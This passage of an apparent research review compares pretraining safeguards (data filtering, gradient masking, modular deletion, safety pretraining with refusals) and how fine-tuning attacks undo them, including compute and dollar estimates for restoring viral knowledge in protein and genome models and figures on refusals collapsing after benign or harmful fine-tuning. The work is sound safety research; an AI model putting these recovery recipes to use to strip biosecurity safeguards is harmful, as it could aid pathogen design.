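Another group of methods lets the model train on the dangerous text but directs what it learns into a small part of the network, which the developer deletes before release. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) tested one such method, selective gradient masking, in *Beyond Data Filtering*. They trained a model of 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia and reserved a small share of each layer's weights for biology. Articles labelled as biology could update only the reserved weights. While training on some of the other articles, they switched off the reserved weights so that the model learned to work without them. After training, they set those weights to zero.

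Gradient masking is attractive because it tolerates labelling mistakes. If a filter misses a biology article, the model learns from it as usual. With gradient masking, the reserved weights already specialise in the subject, so they absorb most of what the model learns from an unlabelled article. In a test, a model trained on English and Spanish children's stories, including 144 million tokens of unlabelled Spanish. After its reserved weights were deleted, it knew about as much Spanish as an ordinary model learns from 965,000 tokens.

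To measure recovery, Shilov and colleagues fine-tuned on an equal mixture of biology and other articles until the loss on biology matched the unfiltered baseline's. These are the biology tokens each model needed:

- RMU on the unfiltered model: 13 million
- filtering out biology articles: 85 million
- filtering out medicine, chemistry and environmental articles as well: 92 million
- selective gradient masking: 92 million

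Gradient masking was therefore about as durable as filtering, and it took about 5% more compute to reach the same general ability. The whole corpus contained roughly 137 million tokens of biology articles. Surprisingly, the filtered model had to be trained on more than half that many to catch up, even though its slowdown was modest, with a biology loss matching that of an unfiltered model trained with about a twentieth of the compute. Document filtering produced a somewhat larger slowdown in Rathi and Radford's experiments, and in Glarou and Jaggi's, two or three steps undid it.

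*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe et al., 2026) describes a similar method called GRAM (gradient-routed auxiliary modules). GRAM adds a small module to each layer for each sensitive subject: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and, as a stand-in for specialised code, the programming language Lisp. Text on a subject always updates that subject's module but only sometimes updates the shared weights. From a single training run, a company could give trusted customers a model with every module and publish a version without the virology module.

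The attack uses a fixed amount of data, about half a million tokens per subject, and trains the model on it up to 200 times. The result is a compute ratio, the fraction of its training that the baseline needed to perform as well as the model being tested. A ratio of 1 means full recovery. In a trial with children's stories, where some story topics stood in for dangerous subjects, a smaller attack raised the filtered model's ratio from 0.78 to 0.87 and GRAM's from 0.77 to 0.86. It raised the ratio from 0.84 to 0.98 for a model with MaxEnt, an unlearning method that makes predictions on the target text as uncertain as possible.

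GRAM also worked better than filtering when labels were missing. With half of the real-world training data unlabeled, the ratio on the removed subjects before any attack was 0.60 for GRAM and 0.85 for filtering. Roland and colleagues do not know whether later instruction tuning or preference training would weaken the separation between modules, which matters to developers who want to release a finished assistant as well as a base model.

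### Why the recovery costs differ so much

Glarou and Jaggi's document-filtered model caught up after fine-tuning on about 0.0005% as many tokens as it saw in pretraining. The models in *Deep Ignorance* were still below their baseline after fine-tuning on 0.055%, which is more than a hundred times that share and about 3,000 times as many tokens.

| Study | Model size | Target | Fine-tuning tokens on the target | Share of pretraining tokens | Caught up? |
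|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glarou and Jaggi | 1.03 billion | Medicine | 0.10 million | 0.0005% | Yes |
| Roland and colleagues | 5 billion | Three sensitive subjects | 0.5 million each | 0.0005% each | No |
| Shilov and colleagues | 254 million | Biology | 85 million | 2.3% | Yes |
| O'Brien and colleagues | 6.9 billion | Biothreats | 305 million | 0.055% | No |

The results differ partly because the filtered models had to match different baselines. Glarou and Jaggi's baseline received no fine-tuning, while the one in *Deep Ignorance* kept improving during the attack.

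The tests also measured different things. Glarou and Jaggi used loss on medical papers, while O'Brien and colleagues used answers to questions. Glarou and Jaggi also tested their models on medical questions once loss on the papers had recovered. At 521 million parameters, the filtered model matched the baseline on PubMed papers after 0.12 million tokens. Its loss on the correct answers to medical questions was then 1.54 above the baseline's, up from 1.37 before the attack. This slight worsening probably wasn't specific to medicine, because its loss on general questions also rose a little. But training on 0.12 million tokens did not restore the model's medical knowledge, even though it could then predict medical papers as well as the baseline.

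The filtered model probably learned the style of the PubMed papers, which were written quite differently from the web pages these models had trained on. Before the attack, the 1.03-billion-parameter filtered model's loss on the papers was only 0.21 above the baseline's. A few steps of training on abstracts, citations and the usual phrases for reporting a trial could close that gap while teaching the model very little medicine. The baseline had no such training, so its loss was easy to match.

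The other studies fit this explanation. Shilov and colleagues trained and tested on Wikipedia, so their models had little new style to learn during fine-tuning, and recovery was slow. Roland and colleagues deliberately included general scientific papers in every model's training data, in the same format as the papers on sensitive subjects. Further training on half a million tokens did not bring their larger filtered models up to the baseline. The models in *Deep Ignorance* had also been trained on academic papers before the attack. But these studies differ in many ways, and none changed only the style of the text.

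The breadth of a field may partly explain differences in recovery speed. Medicine is a broad field with much common vocabulary, so average loss can fall quickly, whereas the biothreat questions are about obscure facts. But biology on Wikipedia is also broad, and recovery there took 85 million tokens.

Model size doesn't explain the difference in recovery speed well. The model that recovered slowly on Wikipedia was a quarter the size of the one that recovered in two or three steps. But among Glarou and Jaggi's own filtered models, the number of tokens needed fell only slightly with size, from 0.13 million in the smallest to 0.10 million in the largest.

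The search for a good learning rate is harder to dismiss. Glarou and Jaggi repeated the search for every run of the attack, and found that at the next higher and lower rates the attack was slower or never reached the target. Shilov and colleagues describe no comparable search, so a better-tuned attack might have shortened the slow recovery they reported and narrowed the gap in *Deep Ignorance*.

Differences in the threshold for counting knowledge as restored and in the style of the training text probably explain most of the difference between the DETER and *Deep Ignorance* results. A direct test would fine-tune a filtered model and its baseline on the same papers, with the best learning rate for each, and track both loss and answers to questions. Without that test, 0.10 million tokens is best read as a lower limit on the training needed to restore medical knowledge in that model. The result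 at 305 million tokens is best read as evidence that a gap between filtered and baseline models can remain after a long attack, though that attack may not have been the strongest possible.

### What happens in larger models

Filtering gets stronger as models grow by one measure and weaker by another. Rathi and Radford found that the compute slowdown grew with every increase in model size, for both document and token filtering. But larger models also needed less fine-tuning, as a proportion of their pretraining compute, to recover the lost knowledge. That proportion fell for every safeguard they tested, and fastest for RMU.

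In Glarou and Jaggi's experiments, pretraining grew about ninefold from the smallest model to the largest, from 2.3 billion to 20.6 billion tokens, but the number of tokens needed to undo document filtering fell slightly. As a share of pretraining, it dropped from about 0.006% to 0.0005%. The number needed to undo DETER rose from 0.39 million to 2.09 million tokens, which is encouraging, but it was also a smaller share of pretraining in the largest model than in the smallest. The exact trend is uncertain because Glarou and Jaggi pretrained each model only once and used a weaker suppression setting for the largest.

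Roland and colleagues give the most favourable evidence for filtering, from models of 50 million to 5 billion parameters. The larger the filtered model, the less it learned about the excluded subjects compared with its baseline, and the less it gained from the attack. They suggest that small models improve on any subject mainly by learning how language works in general, which filtering leaves intact, while larger ones gain more from specialist text. However, the attack used half a million tokens for every model, while the baseline's training data grew with model size. The attack was therefore about a fifth the size of the text the smallest baseline had seen on each subject, but about 0.2% for the largest. As the researchers note, one would expect a proportionally smaller attack to achieve less.

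The trend could also reverse. Rathi and Radford warn that a sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples a filter misses, or from a few in the prompt. They call for tests on models larger than 7 billion parameters, about the size of the largest model in these experiments.

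## Filtered protein and genome models after fine-tuning

Biologists write a protein as a string of letters, one for each amino acid, and DNA in an alphabet of four letters. Protein and genome language models train on millions of these strings by predicting hidden or upcoming letters, much as text models predict words. They learn which sequences are plausible in nature, so researchers can use them to estimate the effect of a mutation or design a new protein. Developers often release these models with open weights. Some first remove viral sequences from the training data, because a model that predicts these sequences well might help someone design a dangerous virus.

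Evo 2 is a genome model with up to 40 billion parameters, built by the Arc Institute, a Californian research organisation, and its partners. In *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*, Brixi, Durrant and colleagues report that the training data left out viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals, plants and fungi, but kept viruses that infect bacteria. The model's scores did not correlate with laboratory measurements on proteins from human viruses, and attempts to generate such proteins with it gave essentially random results. However, the developers warned that further training on a specific task might get around the exclusion. According to EvolutionaryScale's *Model Card for esm3-sm-open-v1*, the company trained its open protein model, ESM3-open, on data from which it had removed viral data and some proteins from organisms on a US government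 list of dangerous pathogens and toxins.

Leaving viruses out of the training data also makes models less useful for medicine. EvolutionaryScale's *ESM3* announcement describes how two companies fine-tuned an earlier protein model on coronavirus data and flagged all 16 Covid variants of concern before the World Health Organization designated them.

### Filtered and unfiltered models at five sizes

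Maiwald and colleagues tested this kind of filtering with matched pairs of models. They used the design of ESM-2, a popular protein model, and trained versions with 8 million, 35 million, 150 million, 650 million and 3 billion parameters. Every model trained on about 315 billion tokens, each one an amino acid, from a collection of nearly 50 million proteins. The researchers built four filters, each removing everything the narrower ones did and more:

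| What the filter removes | Sequences removed | Share of the collection |
|---|---|---|
| Virus families that infect humans | 55,929 | 0.11% |
| Virus families that infect eukaryotes | 130,503 | 0.26% |
| All viruses | 434,907 | 0.88% |
| All viruses and similar non-viral proteins | 2,363,337 | 4.77% |

At 3 billion parameters, they could afford only an unfiltered model and models with the two broadest filters.

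They evaluated the models in three ways. The simplest was to hide one amino acid at a time in unseen proteins and measure the loss on the missing letter. To test predictions about mutations, they scored each change by comparing two probabilities:

**score = log P(new amino acid) − log P(original amino acid), with that position hidden**

The researchers then calculated the correlation between the model's ranking of mutations and rankings from laboratory experiments, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. In the last test, a simple classifier used the model's internal attention values to predict which distant parts of a protein chain touch when it folds.

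Removing all viral proteins had these effects on performance on viral proteins, compared with an unfiltered model of the same size:

| Parameters | Increase in loss | Change in mutation correlation | Change in contact precision (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 million | 0.006 | +0.001 | No material drop |
| 35 million | 0.019 | −0.002 | No material drop |
| 150 million | 0.074 | −0.019 | −1.58 |
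| 650 million | 0.125 | −0.068 | −1.70 |
| 3 billion | 0.173 | −0.124 | −2.80 |

The gap grew because the unfiltered models gained more from size. Between the smallest and largest models, the correlation on viral mutations rose by 0.196 without filtering and by 0.071 with filtering. On non-viral proteins it rose by about 0.23 either way. Filtering changed the loss on non-viral proteins by no more than 0.008 at any size, and the largest filtered model was slightly better at predicting their contacts. The trend agrees with what Rathi and Radford, and Roland and colleagues, found in text models. Maiwald and colleagues trained only one model for each combination of size and filter, so small differences between sizes may be chance.

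The effect of filtering varied widely between virus families, which the averages do not show. In the 3-billion-parameter model, retroviruses accounted for about 78% of the increase in loss among the families with enough test sequences to compare. They were also the only family with a statistically clear drop in mutation prediction performance. The unfiltered models had performed best on retroviruses, so they had the most performance to lose there. Filtering barely changed the mutation predictions for some other families, so a good average result does not show that a filter works for any particular virus.

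Broader filters increased the loss on viral sequences more, but with diminishing returns. At 650 million parameters, the broadest filter removed 42 times as many sequences as the narrowest but increased the loss only about 1.6 times as much. The narrower filters reduced performance mostly on the virus families they removed, with little effect on other viruses.

### Restoring what the filter removed

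Maiwald and colleagues attacked the filtered models by fine-tuning them on the 434,907 viral sequences for 5,000 steps, or about 1.3 billion tokens. They counted a model as recovered when it matched the unfiltered model's average score from the end of pretraining. Models of every size recovered on both loss and mutation prediction.

The largest model needed 14 to 24 exaFLOPs to recover its loss, where one exaFLOP is 10¹⁸ computing operations. An Nvidia H100 chip can theoretically do 989 trillion operations a second, and the researchers assumed that training would use 34% of that, at a rental price of $4 an hour. For the upper figure:

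**24 × 10¹⁸ ÷ (0.34 × 989 × 10¹²) ≈ 71,000 seconds ≈ 20 hours ≈ $79**

The lower figure comes to $47. On mutation prediction, the same model recovered after 4.8 to 7.1 exaFLOPs, or roughly $16 to $23.

Even these small figures overstate the compute needed to recover performance on some viruses. In the smaller models, the researchers tracked recovery on unclassified viruses and viruses that infect bacteria, where performance returned slowly. At 650 million parameters, recovery on this group took 4.1 to 4.6 exaFLOPs, while performance on human-infecting viruses had already recovered by the first check, after at most 0.6 exaFLOPs. The researchers also used a single learning rate for all model sizes and tried no other kind of attack, so a method that needs less compute may exist.

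At 650 million parameters, fine-tuning until viral performance returned raised the loss on non-viral proteins by 0.011 to 0.026, which would matter little to someone interested only in viruses. The increase was larger than the change caused by filtering, but far smaller than the viral gap of 0.36 to 0.44 that fine-tuning closed.

Maiwald and colleagues tested whether the recovered model was still worse than the baseline in ways its average score did not show. They trained the unfiltered, filtered and recovered 3-billion-parameter models further on laboratory measurements of mutations. On unseen viral proteins, the filtered model scored 0.063 below the unfiltered one, while the recovered model came within 0.001 of it. After the original fine-tuning, the recovered model had still scored below the baseline on some individual tests, by as much as 0.136, but the restored ability was evidently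 useful for further training.

Benign fine-tuning also restored some of the lost performance. Training the filtered model only on measurements from non-viral proteins raised its correlation on viral mutations from 0.141 to 0.214. This closed 63% of the gap to the unfiltered model's score before fine-tuning. On a stricter set of viral tests, with no close relatives in the training data, it closed 33%. In *Deep Ignorance*, by contrast, training on Wikipedia articles restored no biothreat knowledge. The measurements probably taught the protein model to rank mutations better in general, including viral ones. The same training also improved the unfiltered model, which remained 0.091 ahead.

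### Why larger models seem harder to restore here

Maiwald and colleagues found that larger protein models needed a greater share of their pretraining tokens to recover. Rathi and Radford had found the opposite in text models built like GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. The token figures below are for loss on the slow-recovering group of viruses, and are calculated from the protein study's compute figures and the steps at which the team tested each model.

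| Parameters | Compute to recover (exaFLOPs) | Fine-tuning tokens | Share of pretraining tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 million and 35 million | Under 0.04 | Under 0.13 billion | Under 0.05% |
| 150 million | 0.29–0.44 | 0.26–0.39 billion | 0.08–0.12% |
| 650 million | 4.1–4.6 | 0.92–1.05 billion | 0.29–0.33% |
| 3 billion | 14–24 | 0.79–1.31 billion | 0.25–0.42% |

The number of tokens clearly rises with model size up to 650 million parameters. Beyond that the ranges overlap, because the researchers tested the largest model's loss at only four points during fine-tuning. Compute still rises, since the largest model takes about four times as much compute per token as the next largest. On mutation prediction, the number of tokens does appear to rise between these two models, from 0.13–0.26 billion to 0.26–0.39 billion.

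Maiwald and colleagues had expected larger models to need fewer tokens. Their larger models improved faster with each fine-tuning step, but they started further behind their baselines, and the bigger gap outweighed the faster learning.

Much of the disagreement with Rathi and Radford may come from how each team set the length of pretraining. The protein models were all pretrained on the same number of tokens, so when recovery took more tokens, it also took a larger share of the pretraining total. Rathi and Radford trained larger models on proportionally more text. By their rule, a 3-billion-parameter model would get 20 times as much pretraining as a 150-million-parameter one. In the protein study, the tokens needed for recovery rose only two- to fivefold between those sizes. If that increase had been the same with the longer pretraining, the share would have fallen.

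This calculation is only a rough guide, because longer pretraining would also change what the models know. At 650 million parameters, the viral gap widened at every point the team checked during pretraining. The learning rate may matter too, since only Rathi and Radford tuned it for each model. For an attacker, total compute matters more than the share, and total compute rose steeply with model size.

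### Fine-tuning Evo 2 without an unfiltered twin

In *Open-weight genome language model safeguards*, Black, Hanke and colleagues (2025) attacked Evo 2, a model that people use, by fine-tuning its 7-billion-parameter version on genomes from 110 viruses that infect humans. They kept 12 others for testing. As a control, they fine-tuned a second copy on genomes from viruses that infect bacteria.

They measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely options a model is choosing among. With four DNA letters, random guessing gives a perplexity of 4. The original model scored 3.84 on the 110 training genomes, and fine-tuning lowered this to 2.16. On the 12 unseen genomes, perplexity improved only from 3.83 to 3.55. The control, which was also fine-tuned, scored 3.73 on the unseen genomes, and the difference between 3.73 and 3.55 was not statistically significant. Much of the improvement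 therefore seems specific to the training genomes.

The models also had to pick out mutations that help a virus evade antibodies, using a virus absent from both pretraining and fine-tuning. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the copy trained on human viruses scored 0.59. The original and the control did no better than chance, and a specialised tool scored 0.8.

These results show that fine-tuning can add some ability on viruses to a filtered genome model, but not how much of the filter's effect it reversed, because nobody has trained an Evo 2 on the same data with the viruses left in. If that model would have scored 0.6 on the antibody test, fine-tuning recovered nearly all of the lost ability, but if it would have scored 0.8, most of the loss remained. Black and colleagues don't estimate how much fine-tuning full recovery would take, which would require the same baseline. They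 also had to cut the longest sequence the model could read from a million letters to 4,096, which may have weakened the model before fine-tuning began.

Wei, Che and colleagues (2025) ran larger tests on the same model in *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*. When they fine-tuned the model on close relatives of a virus species, its perplexity on that species fell within 50 steps to the level of harmless DNA from its original training data. This took 0.72 hours on an H100. Training on more distant relatives helped much less. In one virus family, 2,000 steps produced no significant improvement on a group left out of the training. The protein study also found that models relied on data from the family in question.

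In a separate test, 28.9 H100-hours of fine-tuning raised Evo 2's average correlation on viral mutations from 0.034 to 0.164, close to that of ESM-2, which Meta trained without removing viruses. A score near ESM-2's is a useful sign of capability, but it can't be used to measure what Evo 2 lost through filtering, because ESM-2 is a protein model with a different design and training set.

### What carries over to text models

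The filtered models were far behind the unfiltered ones at release, but someone with the missing data could close the gap cheaply, as in some of the text studies. The protein experiments cover a wider range of model sizes than most text studies and include an unfiltered model for comparison at each size. The dollar figures are harder to apply to text models, mainly because of how an attacker gets the data.

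Most viral sequences are in public databases, labelled by species, so an attacker can download almost exactly what the developer removed. Maiwald and colleagues therefore leave the cost of finding and preparing data out of their estimate. Hazardous text is harder to collect, but the *Deep Ignorance* attack avoided most of that work by using a ready-made collection of papers.

Computing power was cheap in both cases. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that one run of the *Deep Ignorance* attack cost about $50, assuming the reported 17 hours covered all four runs. If each run took 17 hours, it would cost about $170. But the text models were compared with a baseline given the same fine-tuning, which is a harder target. Attackers also need skill. *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*, from the AI governance research group GovAI, describes filtering as a way to slow or deter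 attackers, since fine-tuning has historically taken time and expertise.

Filtering protein data also involves little of the guesswork needed to sort text by subject. Database entries name the organism each protein came from, so a filter can remove a virus family almost completely. The open-book tests in *Deep Ignorance* showed that text models can use facts supplied in a prompt. ESM-2 has no comparable way to look up information, but Maiwald and colleagues warn that protein models that retrieve related sequences might get around a filter without any fine-tuning. A similar approach may work with Evo 2, since Arc Institute's review of the model's first year, *Evo 2*, cites research in which the model learned from examples in its prompt.

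## Refusals and rewritten text in pretraining, tested after fine-tuning

In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) tried to give a model a disposition by putting refusals and explanations of harm into its pretraining data, whereas the filtering experiments were meant to keep knowledge out. The team's SafeLM models have 1.7 billion parameters and use the design of SmolLM2, a small open model. The researchers trained them on 600 billion tokens of educational web pages, code, mathematics and synthetic text. For comparison, they trained a standard model of the same size on the original text.

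### From web page to training text

The team first scored web documents for harm from 0 to 5. A page containing "damn" scores 1, prejudiced remarks without aggression score 3, slurs or detailed references to illegal activity score 4, and threats or instructions for crimes score 5. Each document received the higher of two scores, one from a 7-billion-parameter language model given written instructions and the other from a small classifier trained on about 10,000 examples labelled by an OpenAI model.

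Taking the higher score catches more harmful text but also flags more harmless text. Some language models that the team tried and rejected flagged far too much harmless text. One gave a page of Christmas worksheets for kindergartens a 3, with "illegal activity" as the reason. Such mistakes matter less here than in filtering, because a wrongly flagged page with a middling score is still used for training in rewritten form.

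Meta's Llama 3.1 8B rewrote the documents that scored 1 to 3. For each document, the software picked a format at random, such as a podcast script, a textbook chapter or a conversation between a parent and child. The instructions were to keep all the ideas, explain why any sensitive material was sensitive, and make every sentence safe even out of context. Simpler instructions had produced bland summaries that left out important details. The rewritten text totaled more than 100 billion tokens.

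One original document is a web page for a photograph of a postcard of the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota. The postcard shows two of the Black victims still hanging and the third on the ground, and the page notes that such postcards were popular souvenirs. In the rewritten version, a child asks about the picture, and the parent explains that lynchings are "a very painful part of our history" and connects them with racism. The rewrite explains why the lynchings were wrong, which the original page did not. But the published opening of the conversation mentions neither Duluth nor 1920, so rewriting evidently can blur the facts it is supposed to preserve.

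Documents that scored 4 or 5 became refusal dialogues, in which one speaker declines a request, explains why and, where possible, offers an alternative. The team often replaced the speakers' labels with personal names or occupations so that the model would see refusals from many kinds of people. Llama then turned the dialogues into moral-education articles, written in the third person like pages on an ethics website. For example, a page of racist abuse might become a conversation in which someone asks for insults and gets a refusal, and then an article on why such insults do harm.

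The safety data did not lower the models' average score on nine standard tests, which was 42.9% with the data and 42.8% without it. But the models were weak to begin with. The standard model scored 27.4% on MMLU, where guessing gives 25%, so that test could hardly have detected a loss of academic knowledge.

### Refusals after training on school mathematics

Maini and colleagues gave the standard model and SafeLM the same post-training, which included refusal examples. They then fine-tuned both on GSM8K, a set of school math problems. They measured the attack success rate at each stage. They prompted the base models with the beginnings of harmful texts and the later versions with requests from four public collections.

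| Stage | Standard model | SafeLM |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 44.1% | 28.8% |
| After post-training | 1.6% | 0.7% |
| After benign fine-tuning on GSM8K | 38.8% | 23.0% |

After post-training, the two models looked almost equally safe. Fine-tuning on harmless math problems then undid most of that safety in the standard model and much of it in SafeLM. The team calls SafeLM's increase marginal, which is hard to reconcile with a rise from 0.7% to 23.0%.

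In the abstract of the conference version, Maini and colleagues report that attack success fell from 38.8% to 8.4%, but they don't mention that both figures were measured after fine-tuning on GSM8K. The 8.4% figure also depends on using harmfulness labels to steer the model's output. With ordinary text generation, the rewritten text, refusals and moral education lowered attack success from 38.8% to 23.0%, a drop about half as large.

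The gap between the models was 15.3 points before post-training and 15.8 points after fine-tuning on GSM8K. The tests were different, so the close match may be a coincidence, but it is also what we would expect if fine-tuning removed most of what post-training had added and left the effect of pretraining in place.

The top row of the table also matters to anyone deciding whether to release a base model. The SafeLM base model continued more than a quarter of the harmful texts before any fine-tuning. It is publicly available as *SafeLM-1.7B* from locuslab, the research group's account on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. The GSM8K test started from models that already had refusal training. The team did not test fine-tuning the base model directly on harmless data with no refusals in it, which a user could do.

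On 300 harmless requests about sensitive-sounding subjects, SafeLM refused no more often than the standard model, so indiscriminate refusal does not explain its lower rates.

### Which of the added texts helped

To separate the effects, the team pretrained models on progressively richer data and gave each the same post-training and GSM8K fine-tuning. These are the attack success rates with ordinary text generation:

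| Pretraining data | After GSM8K |
|---|---|
| All the original text | 38.8% |
| Only text that scored 0 | 43.8% |
| Text that scored 0, plus rewritten text | 33.6% |
| The same, plus refusal dialogues | 25.1% |
| The same, plus moral-education articles | 23.0% |

Removing every document with a score above 0 made the model less safe than leaving the data alone. The result for biothreat text, where removal was the only safeguard, was the opposite. Adding the rewritten documents lowered the rate by 10.2 points, and adding the refusals lowered it by another 8.5 points.

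Maini and colleagues' numbers don't support their claim that moral education produced the largest gain. Moral education lowered the rate by 2.1 points according to their chart, or by 5.1 according to their text, which gives the final rate as 20.0%. The chart's figure is probably right, since it agrees with their main results. A two-point difference between single models could easily be chance. The texts were also added in a fixed order, so the moral education articles might have had a larger effect in a model that had not already seen the refusals they were based on.

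### When to introduce the safety data

Maini and colleagues used their safety data, which included rewritten pages and refusals, from the beginning of pretraining. Sam and colleagues, most of whom had worked on SafeLM, tested whether a later start would be better. They trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on 600 billion tokens each. One model got the safety data from the start. Two began with only safe text and got the safety data after 20% (120 billion) or 60% (360 billion) of the tokens. A fourth trained on safe text throughout.

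With ordinary text generation, the base models that started at 20% or 60% were the safest, and the one trained only on safe text was the least safe. Results were similar after instruction tuning, and the models that started at 20% or 60% again did best.

The starting point that works best after benign fine-tuning on GSM8K is less clear, because Sam and colleagues describe it inconsistently. They favour starting between 20% and 60% in the abstract, at 0% or 20% in the caption to the chart of these results, and at roughly 20% in their detailed discussion of the chart. Only 20% fits all three descriptions. The abstract may combine results from different stages, since a 60% start did well before the GSM8K fine-tuning.

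A later start also means less safety data in total, so timing and quantity changed together. Sam and colleagues point out that safety did not rise or fall steadily with the amount of safety data, which suggests that timing has some effect of its own. Their error ranges seem to come from generating new responses, not from pretraining new models, so small differences between start times could reflect chance differences between single pretraining runs.

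They suggest, but did not directly test, that a model may learn safety more deeply once it has a stable grasp of language and ordinary facts, and that very early safety data may teach it only shallow rules. They also trained simple classifiers to tell safe from harmful text using the models' internal activations. The classifiers worked slightly better on models whose safety data started early, but those models were not the safest under ordinary generation, so being able to distinguish harmful text is evidently not enough to make a model avoid producing it.

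Starting earlier did not obviously reduce general ability. Average scores on seven tests ranged from 37.2% for the earliest start to 35.6% for the 60% start. The largest difference was on trivia questions, where the model with the earliest start scored 12.7% and the model trained only on safe text scored 6.0%. Rewritten pages may have preserved facts that the safe-only model never saw. But Maini and colleagues found no such difference on the same trivia test, and all their models scored at least 33%, so the two teams must have run it differently. Models with earlier starts were also slightly more willing to follow harmless requests.

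### Copying the disposition into another model

Pretraining a new model for every product is expensive. *Can Native Safety Travel?* (Shang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether distillation could give a model with standard pretraining SafeLM's resistance to fine-tuning. Distillation trains one model (the student) to imitate another (the teacher).

They used prompts from SafeLM's own safety data. The student writes a response, and at every token the training compares the student's probabilities for the next token with those of the SafeLM base model. For a given position, with *p* for the student's probabilities and *q* for the teacher's:

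**loss = Σ p(v) log [p(v) / q(v)], summed over the student's 16 most likely tokens v**

The loss is large where the student assigns high probability to a token that the teacher considers improbable. If the student starts to comply with a harmful request, training lowers the probability of that continuation at the point where the student went wrong. To keep the student useful, the team combined this loss (weight 0.7) with ordinary training on instructions and refusals (weight 0.3).

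In one example, the request was for tools to collect email addresses from websites. After 250 training steps, the student apologised but supplied information about the tools, and by step 500 it refused.

Shang and colleagues then fine-tuned each model on GSM8K for one pass. The table gives average attack success rates on the four collections of requests that Maini and colleagues used, and average accuracy on four tests of general ability before the mathematics training.

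| Model | Before GSM8K | After GSM8K | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeLM 1.7B | 0.2% | 0.8% | 27.4% |
| SmolLM2 1.7B, post-training only | 2.6% | 14.2% | 48.0% |
| SmolLM2 1.7B, distilled | 0.2% | 5.2% | 48.2% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, post-training only | 0.6% | 18.7% | 51.3% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, distilled | 1.7% | 11.6% | 51.1% |
| Llama 3 8B, post-training only | 0.5% | 16.7% | 52.1% |
| Llama 3 8B, distilled | 0.4% | 11.9% | 54.5% |

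Distillation transferred part of the resistance. In SmolLM2, it closed about 60% of the gap between SafeLM's increase after fine-tuning on GSM8K and the increase in the model with only post-training. The benefit was smaller in the Llama models, which split text into tokens differently from SafeLM, so the team had to match groups of tokens that covered the same words. On one of the four collections, the distilled 8-billion-parameter model complied slightly more often than its counterpart without distillation.

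Both the teacher and the method mattered. When the teacher was a SmolLM2 that had learned to refuse only in post-training, the student's rate rose to 15.8% after fine-tuning on GSM8K. When the student learned from SafeLM's responses instead of its own, the rate rose to 15.5%. Neither student was better than the model with post-training only.

These results suggest that SafeLM's pretraining gave it a resistance that ordinary refusal training does not provide. They also weaken the case for building safety into every pretraining run, since a student model can acquire some of that resistance afterwards.

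SafeLM did much better in Shang and colleagues' tests than in the original experiments, where its rate after fine-tuning on GSM8K was 23.0%. They tested locuslab's released *SafeLM-1.7B Instruct*, whose file name lists rewriting, refusals and moral education but no labels, so label-guided generation doesn't explain the improvement. Differences in the fine-tuning settings or in how each team generated responses may explain it. The two teams agree that safety pretraining helps, but their rates can't be compared directly.

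Most of the gap in general ability between SafeLM and the released SmolLM2 must come from training differences other than safety data. SmolLM2 scored 49.6% on MMLU, while Maini and colleagues' own standard model, trained without safety data, scored only 27.4%. Shang and colleagues, who compared SafeLM with SmolLM2, present SafeLM's low score as a possible downside of safety pretraining. The other training differences also make SafeLM's lead over SmolLM2 weaker evidence about safety data than the original matched comparison. The distilled students are easier to interpret, because each started from the same base model as its counterpart.

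The method also worked in two other settings with benign fine-tuning. After fine-tuning on school science questions, a model that handles both images and text complied with 8.8% of harmful requests if SafeLM had been its teacher and 33.3% if it had received only ordinary safety training. In the second setting, the teacher was a filtered model from *Deep Ignorance*, and the student already knew some of the biology its teacher lacked. The student scored 31.3% on the fill-in version of the biothreat test after distillation and 32.0% after fine-tuning on GSM8K. With RMU, an unlearning method, the score rose from 28.1% to 36.3%. But the distilled student still scored well above its teacher's 24.6%, and fine-tuning on mathematics doesn't measure how quickly it would relearn biology from biology papers.

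### Adversarial fine-tuning

To test a deliberate attack rather than training on school mathematics, O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned a SafeLM model and its standard counterpart on 3,900 harmful requests paired with compliant answers. They went through the examples five times, in 1,218 steps, and then tested both models on 250 new requests. GPT-4o graded the responses on whether the model refused and how correct and specific its answer was, which gave an overall score between 0 and 1.

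Before the attack, the standard model scored 0.16 and the SafeLM model scored 0. The attack removed SafeLM's advantage. When it updated all the weights, the standard model's score rose to 0.55 and SafeLM's to 0.56. When it trained only a small set of added weights, the scores rose to 0.54 and 0.57.

O'Brien and colleagues conclude that the SafeLM models were slightly more resistant on average. That average includes versions they had given other defences, and the advantage comes from the versions with circuit breaking. Of these, the SafeLM model scored 0.38 and 0.41 after the two attacks, compared with 0.51 and 0.56 for the standard model. The pretraining data may have made circuit breaking more durable but gave no protection on its own.

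They call the SafeLM model "filtered", which is a little misleading because its file name indicates that its data also included rewritten text, refusals and harmfulness labels. The experiment therefore tests most of the SafeLM recipe, not just the removal of harmful text. The standard model's file name suggests that it may already have been fine-tuned on GSM8K, which could explain why it was less safe before the attack. If so, SafeLM had an extra advantage before the attack but still lost it afterwards.

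Shang and colleagues tried a milder attack, replacing part of the GSM8K data with an equal number of harmful questions and answers. They then tested the models on 500 harmful questions from the same source. With 10% harmful data, the distilled SmolLM2 complied with 51.0% of the questions, and the model with only post-training complied with 57.4%. At 20% and above, the two complied at about the same rate. SafeLM complied less often than either, with 23.2% of the questions at 20% harmful data and 40.8% at 40%.

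The two teams' results for SafeLM may differ because one attack was stronger. GSM8K has about 7,500 training problems, so the 40% mixture contained roughly 3,000 harmful examples, diluted with mathematics. O'Brien and colleagues used 3,900 harmful examples without mixing in other data, and repeated them five times. SafeLM's training may slow a weak attack without stopping a stronger one. But Shang and colleagues again compared SafeLM with the much more capable SmolLM2, so part of SafeLM's lead may not come from safety data. O'Brien and colleagues made the fairer comparison, using a standard model from the original SafeLM experiments. Their attack still ran for only about an eighth as many steps as the one that the biothreat-filtered models partly withstood.

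## Conditional pretraining with safety labels in the text

The lowest attack success rate Maini and colleagues measured after fine-tuning on GSM8K was 8.4%. They got it by pretraining on labelled text and then steering the model's output with software that relied on the label. People who download a model can run it without that software, so for open weights it matters how much of the protection is in the model itself.

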